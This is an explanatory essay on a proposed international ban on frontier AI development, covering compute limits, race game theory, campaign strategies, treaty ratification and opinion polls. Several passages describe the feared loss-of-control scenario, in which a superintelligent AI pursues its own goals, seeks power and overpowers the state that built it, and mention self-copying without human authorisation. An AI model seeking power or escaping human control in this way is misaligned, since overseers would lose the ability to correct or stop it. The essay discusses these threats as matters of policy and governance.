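# An international ban on frontier AI development: political will, treaty design and verification

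## What a ban would forbid and why one country cannot impose it

Under a proposed international ban on frontier AI development, states would forbid anyone in their jurisdiction to develop AI beyond a stated limit. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. The frontier moves quickly. In March 2023 it was GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

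Most campaigners for a ban worry less about these systems than about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have no agreed definition of the term, and its own definition covers only tasks that matter to the economy. The White House told reporters that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 summit to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Campaigners still use the older, much narrower sense.

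### Training, inference and compute

A current AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Frontier models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Training sets the weights. A computer runs a piece of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It does this over trillions of words, and later stages reward the model for solving problems. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and it does not change the weights. A state could therefore prohibit new training and leave every existing chatbot in service.

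Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP (a "floating-point operation") is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025. The standard yardstick for chips is the H100, which the American company Nvidia brought out in 2022 and which cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. It can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run project gets perhaps 40 percent of that. A single H100 would then need

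4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 10¹⁰ seconds

to train such a model, which is about 317 years. Four thousand of them would need a month. The leading companies' largest runs take more compute than this.

A single chip also has too little memory. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so a developer needs 25 chips just to store the model and many more to train it. The chips must exchange results constantly, so developers usually pack them into data centres with very fast connections.

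"Compute" means the computing power used to train, study or run AI, and also the chips that supply it. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Most plans for policing a ban start from the fact that thousands of expensive chips are far easier to find than a computer program.

### Ban, pause, cap, slower pace and red lines

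Public debate runs together five proposals that would forbid quite different things.

A ban is a binding prohibition on developing AI beyond a stated limit, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and more than 71,000 people have signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Everything short of superintelligence would remain legal, but the statement gives inspectors no way to measure how close a project is to that limit. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 would make the prohibition permanent and create a Cabinet-level department to enforce it, though as national law rather than an international agreement, as Barrett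 (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

A pause stops work for a fixed time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and over 30,000 people signed. Developers could have kept using GPT-4 and training weaker systems, and after six months they could have trained any system. People use "moratorium" for both a pause and a conditional ban, which causes confusion.

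A cap on compute limits the size of a training run rather than what the resulting system can do. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants development halted, would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of their figure for DeepSeek-R1. Running existing models would stay legal, as would smaller training runs, though some would need official approval. A cap is attractive because inspectors can count FLOP, but better algorithms can produce a more capable system with the same amount of compute. The institute's draft, a ban with a cap as its main instrument, therefore also restricts research.

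An agreement to slow AI development would delay new systems, including superintelligence, without making any of them illegal to build. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Some signatories doubt that deliberate pacing would do more good than harm, and want a plan only because they think improvising in a crisis would be worse. In September, New York state lawmakers went further in a letter calling on the companies to immediately negotiate a pacing framework that outside parties could check (New York State Assembly, 2026).

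Red lines are prohibitions on particular uses or behaviours of AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, gives as examples prohibitions on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and on systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Developers could still build stronger general-purpose models if they avoided what was prohibited. Some red lines nevertheless come close to a ban. If superintelligence can be reached only through AI that improves itself, a strict rule against self-improvement would prevent much of the development leading to it.

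### The danger that proponents have in mind

Engineers train a model until its weights produce good results on the training tasks, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can yet tell from the weights how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation. Proponents of a ban fear that a system far more capable than people, with goals slightly different from the intended ones, would seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and that nobody could then stop it. This is commonly called "loss of control" (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025), and the worst case is human extinction. Some people support a halt for other reasons, including mass unemployment, AI-designed biological weapons and the risk that a state close to losing the race would start a war.

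Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. In a survey of about 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Roussel and colleagues give about 5 percent as the usual median forecast for extinction itself.

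These numbers are opinions about an event without precedent, and no experiment supports them. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that developers do not yet know how to make such systems reliably safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed "for much longer".

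### Why stopping alone does not work

If the United States stopped on its own, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years. A country that stopped alone would therefore lose its lead and only briefly delay the danger, because developers elsewhere would continue. Opponents draw a different conclusion from the same facts. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", where the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Companies face the same problem with one another, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" complained.

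The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In the table below, each state either stops or races. Each cell gives the outcome's value to the United States first and to China second, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
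| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China stops (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. A promise does not help, since each side would gain by breaking it. An agreement has to change these numbers, for instance by making it likely that the other side will discover a violation and respond before the violator benefits.

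The table rests on an assumption about what leaders want, which can be disputed from both directions. Leaders who see little danger may prefer a race to a mutual stop. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes such a game, in which two reckless players each earn 2 per round and two careful players each earn only 1. The players in that game have no reason to agree to be careful unless the risk of losing everything through recklessness can rise above about 13 percent, a threshold that depends on the payoffs the experimenters chose.

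Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it invites a pre-emptive attack and makes loss of control more likely, so racing is a bad choice even for the leading country. Each state would then rather have both stop than win the race, which swaps the 3s and the 4s in the table. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Stopping is now the best reply to a rival who stops, but racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, and neither side is confident that the other will stop.

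A stripped-down version of the model that Roussel and colleagues built shows where one situation turns into the other. Take two evenly matched states, and let a safe victory be worth 1 and a defeat 0. If both hold back, each keeps an even chance of a safe victory later, worth 0.5. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, at a cost *C*. A state that races while its rival holds back is sure to get there first, so its expected payoff is

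0.85 − 0.15*C*.

This is more than 0.5 when *C* is below about 2.3. In that range, the state would cheat on an agreement if it could, and the prisoner's dilemma holds. Once leaders believe that losing control would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good, they would still race against a rival that is racing, but not against one that has stopped. The full model also allows for a gap between the two states and uncertainty about who would win. Its further outcomes include one in which the leading state stops and the trailing state takes the opportunity to race.

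Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, but that the room for one currently looks limited. The 15 percent comes from opinion surveys, and two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The exercise does show that the answer depends on *C*, which in these models is whatever leaders believe it to be.

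### Declarations, treaties and the two routes

Governments can make an agreement as a political declaration or as a treaty, but only a treaty creates obligations under international law. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed, in a political declaration, that humans and not AI should control the use of nuclear weapons. The first treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful AI may become. The red lines campaign hopes that a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers will lead to negotiations on a binding treaty.

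Signing a treaty usually commits a state only to not undermining the treaty's purpose until the full obligations apply. They apply once the state has ratified the treaty, formally confirming its consent, and the treaty has entered into force. In the United States, the president may ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have voted in favour. With all 100 present, that means 67 votes, more than either party has held since the 1960s. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999 and the United States has never ratified it. Presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule for some binding agreements by seeking a simple majority in both houses of Congress, as Nixon did for the 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles. A later Congress or president can undo such an agreement, but the same is largely true of treaties.

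All of this assumes that governments want a ban, and supporters of a ban disagree about how to bring that about. One strategy, the persuasion-first route, is to convince the public and leaders of the danger and leave the details of a treaty for later. It aims to build political will, the readiness of a state's decision-makers to accept the burdens of an agreement and keep to it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is an example. Its organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that each opponent would know that the others exist. In the model, persuasion works by raising *C*.

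The design-first route means preparing treaty text and verification methods before governments are ready to sign. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement, and it matters most where each side would cheat if it could. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their draft does not exist, but they wrote it because leaders who suddenly want an agreement may have little time to work one out.

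Governments have made little progress on either route. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Sanders's proposal is still a bill. As of December 2026, no ban on frontier AI development binds any state.

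## The argument for building political will first

Supporters of the persuasion-first route say no ban exists because most of the people who could agree to one do not yet believe they are in danger. Their argument has four premises.

1. Superintelligence would endanger every state, whoever built it.
2. Leaders who understand this will want a ban out of self-interest.
3. Enough leaders and voters can come to understand it in time.
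4. Once states share a clear goal, negotiators can settle the rules and the means of verification.

If all four are true, the main obstacle to a ban is a lack of conviction, and the treaty text can wait.

### A danger to the builder as well

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit he founded that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (*Persuasion*, 2026), he argues that nobody would control a superintelligent system the way a government controls its nuclear weapons. He expects such a system to pursue its own objectives and says it could overpower the security forces of the state that built it. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside AI models, and concludes that no country has an interest in building superintelligence or in anyone else building it.

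When MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published its communications strategy in 2024, one commenter disputed the danger and put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at under 20 percent. The commenter mainly objected that MIRI relied on analogies and had made no distinctive predictions about what would happen before the disaster, so nobody could test its theory until too late. Others replied that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it. They gave the example of people who watched birds and guessed centuries ahead that humans would fly, though they were wrong about the wings. But scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast that of 2040, and it seems fair to ask for something similar here. The criticism weakens the claim that extinction is nearly certain, but it does much less to weaken a claim that the chance is 10 percent, which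 is compatible with the commenter's own estimate.

### From understanding to self-interest

In the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI answer the question *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* with "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that leaders who expected to die along with their children would sign a treaty and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them.

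They also describe a case in which this reasoning fails. A leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to go ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that those odds are badly wrong because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence.

They may be conceding more than they need to. The simple model in the previous section fixed the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent. If a leader puts the risk at *p* instead, the same calculation favours racing against a rival who has stopped only while the cost of catastrophe, *C*, is small enough:

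*C* < (0.5 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

At a risk of 5 percent, the limit is 9, so a leader who thought a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as victory would be good would prefer a mutual halt, even at the odds that Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a lost cause. The limit falls to 4 at 10 percent and to 1 at 25 percent. Campaigners have to convince leaders that the risk is real and that the loss would be enormous, but they don't have to convince anyone that doom is certain.

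The calculation assumes that the rival has stopped. PauseAI is an international network of protest groups. Its published strategy, *Theory of Change*, concedes that politicians who knew the risks might still refuse to slow AI down in their own country because of the economic and strategic benefits. PauseAI therefore asks for an international pause. The trust dilemma arises again here, because each government needs good reason to think that the others are convinced of the risks, and a leader can express alarm in public without feeling any.

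Yudkowsky and Soares also address leaders who remain unconvinced. They imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believing that their survival depends on nobody building superintelligence, and making clear that they would act in self-defence against anyone who tried. A sceptical leader elsewhere would probably not want to test them. But that leader would be complying out of fear of the coalition rather than of AI, and would have a strong reason to cheat in secret. The coalition would need a way to detect cheating, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a treaty requires real monitoring.

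### How the campaigns try to persuade

MIRI spent two decades mainly on technical research into making AI safe before it turned to governments and the public. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI says it tries to convince politicians rather than bargain with them because legislators pass laws by trading concessions, and it fears they would weaken a law against superintelligence until it was useless. It expects strong enough laws only if policymakers understand that building such systems would kill everyone, including their own children. It therefore speaks bluntly and accepts that some people will stop inviting it.

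The strategy has three audiences: policymakers and their staff, the advisers they trust (especially those with experience in national security), and the general public, whom elected politicians want to please. MIRI imagines someone hearing the warning on a talk show, looking it up, finding a book or website that explains it properly, and then following regular commentary. MIRI leaves protests to other groups.

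The book was the largest product of this plan. MIRI (2025) reported that it reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI said it was too early to know how much action would follow.

MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum in April 2026 on the threat from AI and the need for international cooperation, where he complained that Congress had held no serious discussion of the subject. His September bill made him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed him earlier. Nobody can say how much the briefing contributed, but the bill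 is the sort of result the strategy aims for.

ControlAI is trying to build political will through legislatures. Its strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to design policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone who matters in the democratic process, from legislators to civil servants and journalists, and ask them to take a position. National laws would come first and build pressure for a treaty. ControlAI (2026) starts by raising awareness because stopping superintelligence will take money, diplomatic leverage and sustained attention, and it believes that countries will not commit these without deep conviction. Its staff write to legislators they have never met, brief those who reply, and ask them to sign a statement and then speak up in parliament. By March 2026 they had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries.

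Britain is the test case for building political will first. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that about three full-time advisers gathered 125 signatures from British parliamentarians in sixteen months, and that roughly half of the previously uncommitted politicians they met went on to sign. The campaign was among the fastest when compared with eight others in Britain. Both writers acknowledge that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and politicians who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the invitation.

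The wording of the statement matters more than the speed. Signatories agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but they ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not a ban. Campaigners also face well-funded competition. Over roughly the same period, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one between a minister and ControlAI.

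In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a ban on superintelligent AI in a bill that ControlAI had drafted. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Sobel defended the bill as a way to make ministers face the threat before Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. ControlAI has shown that a small team can get legislators to take the danger seriously, but it has not yet changed a government's policy.

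PauseAI relies on volunteers. Its protests attract journalists and recruits, and the recruits then write to and meet politicians. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), Joseph Miller, who directs the British branch, describes two ways this might succeed. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby every member of parliament whenever AI comes up, as the US sugar industry does on sugar policy. In the other, protests keep growing until an AI disaster shocks the public, a million people march in London, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a global pause.

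PauseAI UK is a long way from either. Two people came to its first protest in 2023, and about 300 joined a march it co-organised in February 2026. Around 1,000 attended a PauseAI rally in November, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). When Miller wrote, he could count on perhaps 100 volunteers to turn up.

A commenter put the chance of the mass-movement scenario at about half a percent by multiplying a 50 percent chance that growth continues, a 10 percent chance of the disaster and a 10 percent chance that the government responds. Miller replied that a government would be much more likely to respond after such a disaster, and put the chance of the disaster nearer to 30 percent. If the chance of a response were 50 percent and the growth estimate stayed the same, the result would be 7.5 percent. Britain would still have to persuade the United States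 and China to join.

### Whether understanding can come in time

The largest jump in support so far came from Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. He left after four months and warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post soon passed 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He left before he owned any shares, so nobody could plausibly accuse him of talking up the company's value, and two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he wrote, as Fortune (2026) reported. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, and Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that people were suddenly understanding the message.

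This is encouraging for anyone who fears that persuasion must take decades, but it also suggests that the timing is largely outside the campaigners' control. They can prepare for such a moment and give newly worried people something to join. Signing up in an alarming week still falls short of the deep conviction that ControlAI thinks necessary. The event that finally convinces governments might also come after someone has built the AI that the ban was meant to prevent.

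Leaders may have to be convinced even earlier, while a ban can still be verified. Miotti expects algorithms to improve and chips to become smaller and more efficient, perhaps until a superintelligence project is too small to monitor. He thinks this could happen within a few years.

MIRI's answer is to prepare for leaders recognizing the danger late. In its 2024 strategy, it asked governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch" while the campaign continued, meaning international controls on compute and procedures to halt dangerous development quickly once leaders decide to. This addresses the timing problem well, but it gives up the strict order of persuasion first and design later, because somebody has to build the off-switch before most leaders want to use it.

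### Decisions made in Beijing

Letters from constituents can influence a member of parliament, but they have no obvious equivalent in China, where Communist Party leaders would decide whether to accept a ban. MIRI directs most of its policy work at the US federal government, and ControlAI plans to expand across the G7, a group of wealthy democracies. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* that PauseAI's French branch planned a march in November 2026 from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, which would at least put the demand to both governments.

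MIRI replies, citing official statements it has compiled, that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. These statements are a fair reason to think that Beijing would come to talks, but a willingness to discuss governance falls well short of a willingness to stop frontier AI development.

Convincing the leadership would also be only the start. ControlAI's longer policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, with licences enforced by independent national regulators. Critics who know Chinese politics doubt this could work in China, because regulators in a one-party state answer to the Party. In 2020, for example, the securities regulator stopped the payments company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, under pressure from leaders alarmed by its founder Jack Ma's criticism of financial regulation.

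Local government is a second weak point. Local officials' careers depend heavily on growth and investment, so these officials have good reason to protect a successful AI company from inspectors. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI company might also get around the rules itself, for instance by dividing a project into training runs that each fall below the licensing limit.

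These critics think the plan needs repair but could still work. China's civil nuclear regulators are not independent of the Party either, yet they are competent and work alongside international inspectors. Central inspection teams could bypass local officials, and the Party committees already inside technology companies could pass orders down. All of this depends on the leadership wanting the ban enforced. A campaign would have to convince far fewer people in Beijing than in Washington, but Western campaigners have shown no reliable way of reaching those in Beijing.

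### Leaving the rules to negotiators

Sceptics often ask what an international AI treaty would contain. Defenders of the persuasion-first route reply that governments rarely know the contents of a treaty when they start negotiating it. Two countries that open trade talks both want more trade, but each has industries to protect, and they find out by bargaining what the other will give up. Some talks collapse, and those that succeed produce a text nobody could have written in advance. By the same reasoning, it is too early to say that China or the United States would never agree, since neither has stated its terms and a concession on something else might change its answer. A treaty can also include a procedure for updating its rules as the technology changes.

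Defenders of this view argue that negotiators need a shared purpose. They contrast the recent pandemic agreement, which was weak because governments never agreed on its purpose, with the long series of nuclear treaties between states that all wanted to avoid nuclear war.

Governments that share a goal can still disagree seriously about how to reach it. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed eliminating nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on how to do it, and the negotiations failed. With AI, governments would have to decide which chips to track, who may use them, and whether today's most powerful models stay in service. These choices would affect some countries more than others. A limit at the current frontier would preserve the American lead, while one far below it would set the United States back more than China, so two governments equally afraid of superintelligence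 could still reject each other's terms.

Campaigners want different things. PauseAI would have an international agency decide when stronger systems are safe, and would let any sufficiently large group of countries veto the release of a superhuman one. Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence domestically and then organise an international agreement. The partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, an American protest in October 2026, include a nurses' union, the Women's March and several climate groups. A coalition this broad can put a lot of pressure on politicians, but its members might not support the same treaty.

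The analogy with trade talks is also weak because a country can see whether its partner has cut a tariff but cannot easily see whether a rival is training an AI in secret. Defenders of the persuasion-first route grant that a treaty is worth negotiating only if verification and enforcement are possible, and they rely on experts who think they are. Some design work is already under way alongside the campaigning. MIRI has published a draft agreement, ControlAI designs its policies before it approaches politicians, and PauseAI generally defers to groups such as MIRI for treaty text.

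Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book accept the danger for the sake of argument but consider a treaty absurdly inadequate. They say that if a single project could kill everyone, only a world government or a worldwide hunt for anyone who knows how to build such a system could prevent it, and the treaty's supporters would have to accept even a nuclear war with China. The critics doubt that these measures would work either.

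This underrates what Yudkowsky and Soares propose. They say the signatories might have to use military force against a state that pressed ahead. A few powers could agree to do so without forming a world government, and a treaty might also make stricter measures acceptable later. The critics have a point about the margin for error. If any superintelligence would be fatal, one successful evasion is enough to cause disaster, and no past treaty has had a perfect record. At best, then, a treaty could delay superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think a delay of eighty years, about as long as the world has lived with the atomic bomb, might well be enough.

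## How much political will exists among voters, companies and governments

Political will for a ban can exist at four levels. People may hold an opinion about AI, care about it enough to change how they vote, or make a public commitment, and governments may consent to limits on what they do. Only government consent produces a treaty, and the persuasion-first route relies on the other three leading to that consent. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where pollsters find widespread worry about AI. Support for a halt depends heavily on how they ask about it, and President Trump opposes even a slowdown.

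### The worried majority

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults from NORC's randomly sampled panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76 percent to 54.

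The figure was about as high seven months earlier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 percent in February, even though Pew also let people answer "not sure", which 16 percent did. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came between the earlier and later polls and brought tens of thousands of people to the campaigns, but it did not visibly increase the share of Americans who are worried. It may have strengthened the feelings of people who were already worried, which these questions would not measure.

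### Why "too fast" is not support for a treaty

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want safety tests, job protection, slower adoption in schools, or a worldwide halt. Answers to the AP-NORC question about pace do not show which of these a respondent wants.

Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for slowing development over stopping it.

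The best evidence on a ban comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. It had respondents choose between pairs of three policies: a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, mandatory safety standards for companies, and no regulation. The ban beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17 but lost to mandatory standards by 66 percent to 21. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 percent of voters (63 minus 21) chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. That is two-thirds of the ban's supporters in the first pairing, who wanted some control over AI and had no other option for it.

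The comparison favored standards, though, because the institute described them as including guardrails to keep AI from evading human control. If developers don't know how to build such guardrails, as proponents of a ban believe, then voters picked an option that does not exist. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it, which is close to what the *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for. That figure probably overstates support for a ban, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when nobody offers an alternative. The 21 percent measures support for something stricter, a halt at today's frontier.

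Other pollsters have asked about a halt without offering an alternative policy. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults surveyed supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports from the same survey that 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI now. That figure includes 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34 percent who would allow it once developers had shown it to be safe and controllable. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules and to prohibit superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 percent supported the proposal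 and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 percent supported it.

| Poll | What respondents considered | Share for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |
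| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | A temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% |

A politician who proposes a ban can expect majority support until an opponent proposes strict standards instead, which would almost certainly happen in a congressional debate.

Bryson Gillette surveyed voters on the subject again in late September 2026, polling 1,000 who were registered. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Many voters appear to accept the campaigners' central claim already, at least when a pollster puts it to them, but they seem less sure about the remedy.

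### Costs, China and who would be in charge

An international ban would also have drawbacks for the United States, which none of these questions specified. In presenting their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues say they expect the country to forgo useful AI capabilities and give up its technological lead, and they warn that inspections could leak sensitive information. Industry and the financial markets would also lose money.

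One of these drawbacks is falling behind other countries, but in polls more Americans prioritise AI safety than staying ahead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81 percent put safety above staying at the forefront of AI and 14 percent did the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents thought it very or extremely important for the government to prioritise competition with China, while about 8 in 10 thought the same of keeping AI under human control.

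Many Americans still want their country to lead in AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable systems, respondents most often chose "None of the above". The researchers read this as having no opinion, though it could also be distrust. Among the overseers listed, partnerships between countries or between government and business ranked highest.

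In the survey, each extra point a person gave to the importance of monitoring AI was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" (coefficient 0.208; *e*^0.208 is about 1.23). People who were more concerned about Chinese dominance were more likely to choose the US government, but this concern had no significant association with choosing a multinational partnership. People can therefore fear Chinese dominance and still accept international oversight. The survey did not establish whether people imagined China as one of the partners, which matters because a ban would be of little use without China.

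Pollsters have asked very little about treaties. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports majorities in both parties for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. However, a country could give up such weapons and still build superintelligence. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 percent supported coordinating AI standards with allies and 26 percent opposed it. Support was weaker than for most of the domestic measures, and the question did not cover China, the rival whose agreement matters most.

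### Opinion in China and six other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China, in December 2025. In their conjoint experiment, people chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random, so if they chose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature must be attractive in itself. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

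Across all seven countries, a proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large. Only respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom had this preference. Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

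Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, and they wanted government rather than companies to do it. They also leaned towards safety over innovation, but so slightly that the result could be chance (*p* = 0.072). These findings do not show support for a ban, because the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and none would have stopped anyone from developing stronger systems. In the pooled results, people preferred international rules most clearly for warfare, where one country's choices affect another's safety. The same would be true of superintelligence, so Chinese opinion could be more favourable to international rules on it than these averages suggest, but no published survey settles the question.

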